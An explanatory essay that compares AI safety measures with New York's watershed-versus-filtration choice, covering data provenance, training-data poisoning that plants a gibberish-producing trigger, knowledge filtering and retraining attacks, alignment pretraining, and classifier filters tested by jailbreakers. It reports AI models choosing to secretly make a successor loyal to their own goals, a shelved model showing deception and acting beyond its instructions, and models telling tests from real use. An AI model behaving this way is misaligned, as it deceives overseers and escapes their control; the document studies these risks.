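Widening a strip of trees beside a stream also brings diminishing returns. In *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist David Simpson supposes that the first 40 feet of trees remove three quarters of the pollution running off a field, and that each further 40 feet remove three quarters of what is left. After 200 feet, less than 0.1% remains, so widening the strip further would remove almost no more pollution. The National Academies used similar reasoning when they advised New York to spend less on land and concentrate on land near streams. Dividing the cost of the filtration plant the city avoided building by the number of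 protected acres would therefore badly overstate what the city gains from protecting one more acre.

An avoided cost also leaves out benefits that the alternative would not have supplied, such as hiking or a good view. Heal describes how economists estimate some of these benefits from what people spend to visit a place, or from how much more they pay for a house with a view than for a similar one without. New York didn't need such estimates to make its decision, because protecting the watershed already looked cheaper when counting only drinking water.

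### When replacement cost can stand in for value

Economists worked out the limits of this method in an argument about salt marshes. Gosselink, Odum and Pope (1973), in *The Value of the Tidal Marsh*, estimated that fishing and recreation earned about $100 a year from each acre of marsh. Divided by an interest rate of 5%, this made an acre worth $2,000. They then calculated that treating sewage artificially to the standard a marsh achieves for free would cost about $14,000 a year per acre, which made the same acre worth $280,000. They acknowledged that their figures came from estuaries already overloaded with waste.

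Shabman and Batie (1977), in *Estimating The Economic Value Of Natural Coastal Wetlands*, criticised this method. In a later version, they replied to Gosselink and colleagues with the example of a marsh that produces a ton of marine worms a year. Even if a laboratory could breed the worms for $100,000 a ton, the marsh's worms would be worth $100,000 only if somebody was willing to pay that much for them.

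The National Research Council takes three conditions from Shabman and Batie's 1978 article. The cost of a replacement can serve as a stand-in for the value of a natural service if:

- the replacement provides the same service;
- it is the cheapest alternative;
- there is substantial evidence that society would want the service at that price.

The council decided that New York met all three, and that the cost of the plant minus the cost of protecting the watershed could measure the watershed's value to the city as a water purifier. It then added qualifications that considerably weaken this conclusion.

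A plant and a protected watershed can both meet the legal standard, but they don't provide the same service. The council thought they were unlikely to be equally reliable, since storms can overwhelm a plant and can also wash mud and waste off protected land. A plant would probably remove more of the organic matter that reacts with chlorine to form by-products than protected forest would, so Heal's claim that a plant purifies water less well than a natural watershed is doubtful for New York now. But a plant would provide no open space or habitat. Its price may therefore overstate or understate the value of what the watershed does.

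Nobody has shown that the plant in the famous estimates was the cheapest alternative either. The council notes that if reducing demand cost the city less than filtering the same amount of water, the cost of reducing demand would be the right figure for that part of the supply. The city would still have to filter the rest, but a smaller plant would be enough. Several smaller plants might also cost less than one large one. Any such saving lowers the avoided cost and therefore the watershed's apparent value.

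The evidence on demand is better but bears on a narrower question. New Yorkers need water, and without the waiver the city would have had to pay for the filtration plant. Heal considers this essential. He argues that if the Catskills had offered only recreation, and replacing it had cost billions, the city would have gone without. But a legal duty to buy something does not prove that it is worth the price to the people who pay. Households might or might not think the extra safety of filtration is worth a 10% rise in their water bills.

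The Catskill figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the city avoided spending under federal law, provided the estimate of the plant's cost is sound, but it is a poor estimate of the watershed's value.

### What the city saves by postponing the plant

Heal's $7.5 billion is an estimate of the saving if the city never builds the filtration plant. If the city only postpones construction, the saving depends on the length of the delay.

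Suppose the plant costs K to build and m a year to run, and the watershed programme costs p a year. If the city builds now, it pays K at once and m every year. If it waits T years, it pays p a year while it waits, then K at once and m every year. A payment of K in T years is worth K(1+r)^-T today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate used to scale down later sums. Waiting therefore saves K(1 − (1+r)^-T) on construction.

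The city also saves the difference between m and p in each year of the delay. A dollar a year for T years is worth (1 − (1+r)^-T)/r dollars today, so the whole saving is:

K(1 − (1+r)^-T) + (m − p)(1 − (1+r)^-T)/r

At a discount rate of 4%, a dollar due in 30 years is worth about 31 cents today, and a dollar a year until then is worth about $17.29. If the plant costs $6 billion to build, and the plant and the programme each cost $0.1 billion a year to run, the annual costs cancel out and a 30-year delay saves the city about $4.15 billion, or 69% of the construction cost. If the plant costs $10 billion to build and $0.3 billion a year to run, with the programme still at $0.1 billion a year, the saving is about $10.4 billion. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate what New York has saved.

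The formula counts the whole programme as a cost of waiting, but the city's budget office expected most of the watershed spending to continue even with a plant. The formula should count only the part of p that the city would have stopped spending if it had built the plant. The saving grows as that part shrinks.

| Present value of the saving over 30 years at 4% | Programme would stop if the plant opened | Half the programme would continue | Whole programme would continue |
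|---|---|---|---|
| Plant costs $6 billion, plus $0.1 billion a year | $4.15 billion | $5.01 billion | $5.88 billion |
| Plant costs $10 billion, plus $0.3 billion a year | $10.38 billion | $11.24 billion | $12.10 billion |

The right-hand column is closest to the budget office's view. It also gives the weakest support to the idea that the watershed is a cheap natural substitute for the plant, because in that column the city pays for the watershed either way and saves only by not building the plant.

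The saving depends heavily on the length of the delay, and also on the discount rate. In the $6 billion example, a single ten-year waiver saves about $1.95 billion. Over 30 years, the saving is $2.69 billion at a 2% discount rate and $5.21 billion at 7%.

Construction prices could matter even more. The formula assumes that the plant's price will rise only with general inflation over the next 30 years. If it rises 2% a year faster than inflation, the saving in the $6 billion example falls to about $2.65 billion, and if it rises 4% a year faster, waiting saves nothing. Between the highest estimate from 2000 and the lowest from 2024, the price of New York's plant rose about 5% a year, and general inflation explains only around half of that. The estimates are too rough, and the plants they describe too different, to establish a trend, but they are a reason to distrust any calculation that holds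 K constant.

### Data and models as capital

Clean data and a safe model could both count as capital in Heal's sense, since each costs money at the start and then provides a service over time. Their value depends on how long the service lasts.

Training data does not wear out, and a developer can train many models on the same cleaned collection. The record of where the text came from may stay useful longest, because a document's origin doesn't change. If a source later turns out to be harmful, the developer can use the record to find everything that came from it. The developer can also reuse the tools built to clean the data. But developers usually want more and newer text for each model, and they have to clean whatever they add and record where it came from.

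The safety trained into a particular model doesn't last as long. Post-training changes the model's weights, and the developer benefits for as long as it keeps the model in service. A successor pretrained from scratch has new weights, so it starts without the habits that post-training gave the old model. The developer can reuse its written principles, example answers and human ratings, and can use an older model as a teacher through distillation, but it must still pay to train and test the new model. If the developer has released the weights, anyone with a copy can also train the safety out of the model.

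Both assets can lose value without changing. A data filter designed around known dangers will let through material that nobody yet recognises as dangerous, and improving the filter does not remove what a model has already learned from the old data. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is worth less once users discover a way of asking that it doesn't recognise.

New York's watershed programme has aged in a similar way, because chlorine by-products are now a more urgent danger than the pollution it was designed to control. NYC DEP says that many of its programmes have moved from construction to long-term maintenance and that others have largely achieved their purpose. It says it must reassess them against current risks. The land it bought still keeps houses away from the streams, but may do little to reduce by-products.

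Whether an asset is worth buying depends on how much service it gives before the owner has to replace it, not on whether it counts as capital. A filtration plant is capital just as a watershed is, and so is a classifier that a developer trains once and runs for months. In an invented example, cleaning a dataset costs 30 and safety training costs 10 per model. If three models use the dataset, the developer spends 60, or 20 per model. If new threats force the developer to clean the whole dataset again for each model, it spends 40 per model, and cleaning becomes a running cost.

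## Safety built in through training data and training

"Upstream safety" covers three kinds of work. A developer can record where its training text came from, remove some of that text, and train the model to behave well. These protect against different things, and each is worth paying for only if it protects people.

Suppose a website hosts laboratory instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A provenance record would show the developer that the page was in the training data, but the model would still learn from it. A data filter could remove the page, but a user could later paste it into a conversation and ask for help. Training could teach the model to decline that request, but if the developer had released the weights, someone could train the model to comply.

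### Knowing where the data came from

For each document, a useful provenance record lists the web address or supplier, the collection date, the licence or other terms of use, every change the developer made while cleaning the text, and the models trained on it. It also includes a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The developer has to start the record when it collects the text, because a cleaned passage often carries no sign of its origin.

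Such a record matters most when somebody has tampered with a source. Anyone can put text on the public web, but developers had some reason to hope that a few bad pages among billions would be too small a share to do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They planted documents in the training text that were intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

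The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In a reservoir, by contrast, the same amount of waste does less harm in more water, and New York's limit on fecal bacteria is a concentration. In this experiment the concentration of bad documents hardly mattered, so a comparable standard for training data would have to limit their number. That standard would be hard to meet, because a filter that caught 99% of planted documents would still let through 250 if an attacker planted 25,000.

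Gibberish is a mild harm. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test how many would survive a developer's usual cleaning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But when the researchers tampered with fine-tuning data to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

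A model with this kind of flaw behaves normally until somebody uses the phrase, so ordinary safety tests may miss it. If the developer hears of tampering at one website, it can use its record to identify the affected models, though it may have to retrain them. It can't use the record to confirm that a page from a reputable site is harmless.

Leading developers have published little about their data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several had publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the results. Researchers who train small models tend to be far more open, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own code, data and models. Outsiders can therefore examine the data behind an experimental model much more easily than the data behind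 a product that millions of people use.

### Removing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether filtering training data could make an open-weight model safer even after other people altered it. They were concerned with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used related biology from published papers as a safer stand-in, which an existing set of test questions covers.

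The filtering began with a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program searched all the training text and flagged any document that contained at least two of the keywords. This search was fast, took little compute, and left about 92% of the pretraining documents unflagged.

A classifier could then review the flagged documents. The researchers had trained this small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell the target material from ordinary biology and other text. Because it processed only documents the keywords had flagged, it used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

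The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion were a richer mixture for the final stage of pretraining. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword list, which took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the same pretraining data, but for the final stage the researchers used the classifier to choose what to remove.

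On the harder form of the test, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, filtering suppressed the knowledge somewhat less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to undo each safeguard by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted biology. The retraining took 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. Post-training tends to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas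 filtering leaves much less there for retraining to uncover.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping to confuse an attacker further. It didn't help, and in some cases the models' scores on tests of the unwanted knowledge went up.

Filtering the training data failed when a model got the knowledge from another source. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer, and the models trained on filtered data then did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the passage, so the two methods worked better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

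O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little in such cases, because a person could run the search without it. That is true of looking up a fact, but a capable model might still explain a difficult paper or help someone apply it. Filtering training data stops a model from supplying dangerous knowledge from memory, but not from finding it on the web or in a user's files. Filtering therefore only partly meets the first premise, that the upstream measure gives the same protection as a filter on outputs.

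### Useful knowledge lost with the harmful

One objection to data filtering is that it removes useful knowledge along with the harmful. The keyword list did flag a lot of harmless text. In the final stage of pretraining it flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier labeled nearly half of those harmless, so the version that used the classifier removed only 4.96%.

Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because both overlap heavily with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The results are good evidence that filtering doesn't damage a model in general, but they don't measure how much worse the model would be at vaccine research.

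A more precise filter reduces the loss of useful material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on farming could lose a sentence about disease and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

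They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people use are far larger than these.

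A crude upstream filter, such as one that removes whole documents, can also make later safety training less accurate. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on data with tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

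Token filtering depends on accurate labels. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter setting can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text. Medicine is probably easier to label than weapons research because it has a large specialized vocabulary.

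Better labels can't help with knowledge that has both good and bad uses, because a filter can only keep it or remove it. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by teaching the filtered model the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database for the model to consult. Either way, the developer has to decide whom to trust and to control access while the model is in use. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, so its choice of what to filter applies to everyone who lacks the means to retrain the model.

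### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is a modest result. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call that number of steps "not a very large amount", because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

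Getting the text may be the greater obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used biology documents from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to assemble good material. That protection disappears if the missing data is easy to find.

Maiwald and colleagues examined such a case in October 2026. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as text models learn from sequences of words, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effect of a mutation. Developers usually release the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The narrowest set contained only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest contained all viral proteins and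 their close relatives.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, increasingly so in larger models, but left performance on other proteins much the same. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without any viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. At the largest size, most of the lost performance was in a single family, the retroviruses, so the filter's protection was uneven even among viral proteins.

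Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This estimate excludes the cost of finding the data, but most protein sequences are already in public databases.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining to recover, relative to their original training, and they think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger models needed relatively less. All these models are small by current standards, so neither result can reliably predict how much retraining a leading model would need.

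Unlike New York in its watershed, the developer of an open-weight model can't control what data other people add after release. If the data filtered out before training is public, filtering mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to retrain the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the model, or somebody may need to restrict access to the most dangerous data.

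### Shaping how a model behaves

Filtering training data seems better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing bad behaviour. A technical fact may appear in only a small number of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. A tendency to insult people or to obey harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which developers removed toxic text before training, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

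In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI might shape a model's behaviour. Much of this text, in both fiction and safety research, describes machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. The researchers suspected that a model trained on it might learn to behave the same way when told it was an AI assistant.

The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of extra documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faced a difficult choice and acted either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could either give it the goals the developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the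 model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the extra documents | Situations without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

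Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing bad ones. Watershed protection takes the opposite approach, since it aims to keep pollutants out. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the model trained on little text about AI had few examples of such a choice in its data.

The benefit lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples then chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model's earlier training included plenty of it.

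The good examples worked almost as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without repeating the whole run. The method's main drawback was that average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results are promising but far from showing that a leading model would behave well. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through hours of work with real tools. The post-training was also simpler than what large developers use, and it did not target the kinds of bad behaviour tested. Tice and colleagues found that their method did not stop a model from becoming generally badly behaved after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. They warn developers not to rely on the method alone.

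### The censorship objection

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any technique for shaping a model's values could also give it the values of bad actors. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this their main argument in *Position*. They argue that the methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or criticising a government, and that each improvement helps censors too.

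Ball and Hackemann's clearest evidence comes from China, where rules issued in 2023 require the output of AI services to match "socialist core values". According to the press reports they cite, Chinese companies use lists of forbidden keywords to clean their training data, much like the first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The regulator also reportedly requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann think companies may also misuse the methods, and cite Elon Musk's public promise to "fix" the chatbot Grok's answers that he disagreed with.

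The objection applies at least as strongly to output filters. Ball and Hackemann rate controls on a running model as cheap and easy to change but superficial. Filtering pretraining data takes far more money, skill and access, but has the deepest effects. A censor who wanted quick results would therefore start with output filters.

Upstream censorship is harder to notice, though, because a model that has never read about an event may leave it out, whereas a refusal at least shows the user that the subject is off limits. Developers can also introduce this censorship unintentionally. Ball and Hackemann describe studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese training text already reflected state control. A provenance record could at least show developers that much of their Chinese text came from controlled sources.

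Users can give a model information that was filtered out of its training data, which makes filtering unreliable against weapons and also limits its use for censorship. If an accurate history is available elsewhere, a user can paste it into a conversation or retrain an open-weight model on it. But most people would not try this unless they knew that something was missing.

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. Their objection is a good reason for developers to publish which subjects they filter, how much they remove and who decides, but not a good reason to leave instructions for weapons in the training data. Developers could describe their filtering without publishing the dangerous documents, but O'Brien and colleagues' finding suggests that none of the leading developers did so in any detail in 2025.

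### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and offer it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

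Filtering out dangerous knowledge would not have prevented either problem, since a model can deceive people or exceed its instructions without knowing any virology. Both are failures of behaviour, and OpenAI had been training models to behave well for a long time. Yet Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra was more prone to deception than the company's previous models. A developer can't assume that its training methods will work as well on a new model as they did on the last one.

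The case also supports the fifth premise, that someone can check the state of the source in time. OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model, much as a water sample might lead New York to close off a reservoir. A passing result is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model could do well in testing and behave differently afterwards. Water doesn't change when it is sampled, so New York can trust a good result more than a developer can.

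## Filters on what a deployed model reads and writes

A developer that can't fully trust its pre-release tests can keep checking the model while people use it. An output filter scores each request and answer for harm as it appears, and stops the exchange if the score is too high. These filters are the part of AI safety most like a filtration plant, although the harm they screen for often comes from the user.

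### How a filter scores an exchange

A filter's classifier, usually a small language model, gives each piece of text a score, roughly the probability that the text is harmful. If the score passes the developer's threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

A chatbot shows its answer a few words at a time, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic that uses the text so far to predict whether the whole answer will be harmful, and updates its score after every token. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops, but the user keeps the text already shown. A second classifier checks the user's request.

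To train these classifiers, the researchers wrote a set of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then wrote both forbidden and allowed requests and answers, and the researchers added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules, generate new examples and train the classifier again.

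A probe is a much cheaper way to get a score. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them:

z = w·a + b

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. A standard formula turns z into a probability. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters, where a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. They average the score over neighbouring tokens because one odd token could set off a false alarm.

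But a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so the developer probably has to train a new one for each new model.

### Missed harm and false refusals

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million exchanges are harmful. At a high threshold, the filter catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 500 exchanges. At a lower threshold, it catches 98 but wrongly blocks 0.4%, or about 4,000. The lower threshold therefore stops eight more harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about 3,500 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the filter is meant to stop requests about nerve gas, but not if it is meant to stop rude jokes. Even at the high threshold, about 85% of the blocked exchanges are harmless, because harmful ones are so rare.

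Sharma and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they tuned a prototype to resist attack. They invited 405 people to defeat it, offering up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later versions did.

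An improved version was practical to deploy. It raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test it blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, whereas the model without the classifiers refused only 14%. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, so they provide little direct evidence about this one.

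### A cheap check before an expensive one

A filter costs money on every exchange, and nearly all exchanges are harmless, so a good classifier spends most of its time on traffic that doesn't need it. A cascade avoids much of this waste. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of traffic goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per exchange is:

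c₁ + e·c₂

The first check, which uses little compute, can be crude because a false alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. But it must be sensitive, because the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on what the first check flags.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reached their final design in three steps. They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which scores each answer together with its request because some answers look harmless on their own. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute.

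The next design was a cascade of two classifiers. The first checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second, so the average cost was 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the cost of running the second on everything. Newer models and faster software reduced the cost further.

The last step was to put a probe in front of the classifier. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the formula gives 5.5% of the full compute, about an eighth of the previous 43%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. For the exchanges passed on, the system averages the probe's score with the classifier's, which works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

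| System | Cost relative to the earlier design | Implied addition to the cost of running the model | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | About 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | About 7% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
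| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | About 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier. The middle column is an estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues give costs only relative to the earlier design. It assumes that the earlier design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the figure Sharma and colleagues measured. The classifiers guarded different models, so the final system's true added cost could differ, but it is probably around 1% or less.

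The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during a trial in which the filter ran alongside the live service. The filter would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be lower. The new design doesn't explain all of the fall from 0.38%, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

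### How strong the cheap filter is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack counted as a serious weakness, meaning it got at least that much detail on six or seven of the questions.

The table gives little evidence that the final system is stronger than the exchange classifier, because the almost twofold difference comes from testers finding one weakness in the final system and two in the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would still have found at most one weakness in the final system about half the time. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger than the old one. Together they had 8 serious weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, although the questions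 and payments changed between tests.

Paid testers may not be the most dangerous attackers either. Experts outside the payment scheme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal attacks against the two-classifier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues didn't report a similar result for the final system.

A filter can also make a model less useful to attackers who get past it. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while using two methods of evading the older filter. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. Since the drop depends on the method, someone may find one that reduces accuracy less.

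OpenAI also checks in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether the text concerns biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computation, examines only the text that does. The first stage presumably passes on many students' homework questions, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. Two competitors arrived at a cascade, which suggests that the saving in computation doesn't depend on one company's technology. However, the detailed figures all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its filters work. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, have tested versions of its filters.

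### False refusals in a public product

Anthropic knowingly accepted some false refusals when it released a much more capable model in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company set its filters cautiously so that it could launch quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests and these filters covered cybersecurity as well as weapons.

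A user who set off the filter usually got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. This is gentler than refusing, but it removes much of the reason for using the new model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5, without those filters, scored far higher. The filter effectively kept these abilities from attackers, but it also kept them from honest security engineers.

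Anthropic also hid some safeguards from users at first, and later apologised. It explained, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that people can probe a filter they can see, so a visible filter has to be more robust. The company could aim hidden filters more narrowly and release them with few false refusals, but making them visible meant accepting more false refusals until the classifiers improved.

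In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A better classifier can therefore reduce false refusals without letting more harm through, which moving the threshold alone can't do.

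As the main model improves, by contrast, the filter's threshold for blocking should be lower, because a harmful request that gets through can do more harm. Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it and accepted that the filter would keep blocking some harmless work.

### What filters do well

A developer can change a filter without altering the main model, so a new classifier can protect a model that is already in use.

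In principle, a developer could write new rules, generate examples and retrain a small classifier within days. The clearest dated case, Anthropic's Fable 5, took longer. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak prompted the US government to ban it. By 15 June the ban was in force and about 100 cybersecurity leaders were asking for its reversal because they thought it hurt defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Fixing the filter and getting the restrictions lifted took about three weeks at most, whereas New York would need more than a decade to build its filtration plant.

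Filters also let a developer set different restrictions for different users without training a second model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions.

### Where there is no filter

A filter checks only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't prevent misuse of open-weight copies or of a closed model whose weights somebody has stolen. The theft of a strong model would be serious, since Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

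Somebody can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the model, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies doing this through networks of fraudulent accounts and then releasing models without comparable safeguards. Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data collected this way by 90 to 99%. Each request in such a campaign may look like ordinary work, so a filter that scores one exchange at a time has little evidence of the campaign.

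Fraud and political manipulation are also hard to detect from single messages. One polite message from a dating profile is harmless, but thousands of them may be part of a scam. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for monitoring dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. To find these operations, the investigators had to look at what people were doing over time.

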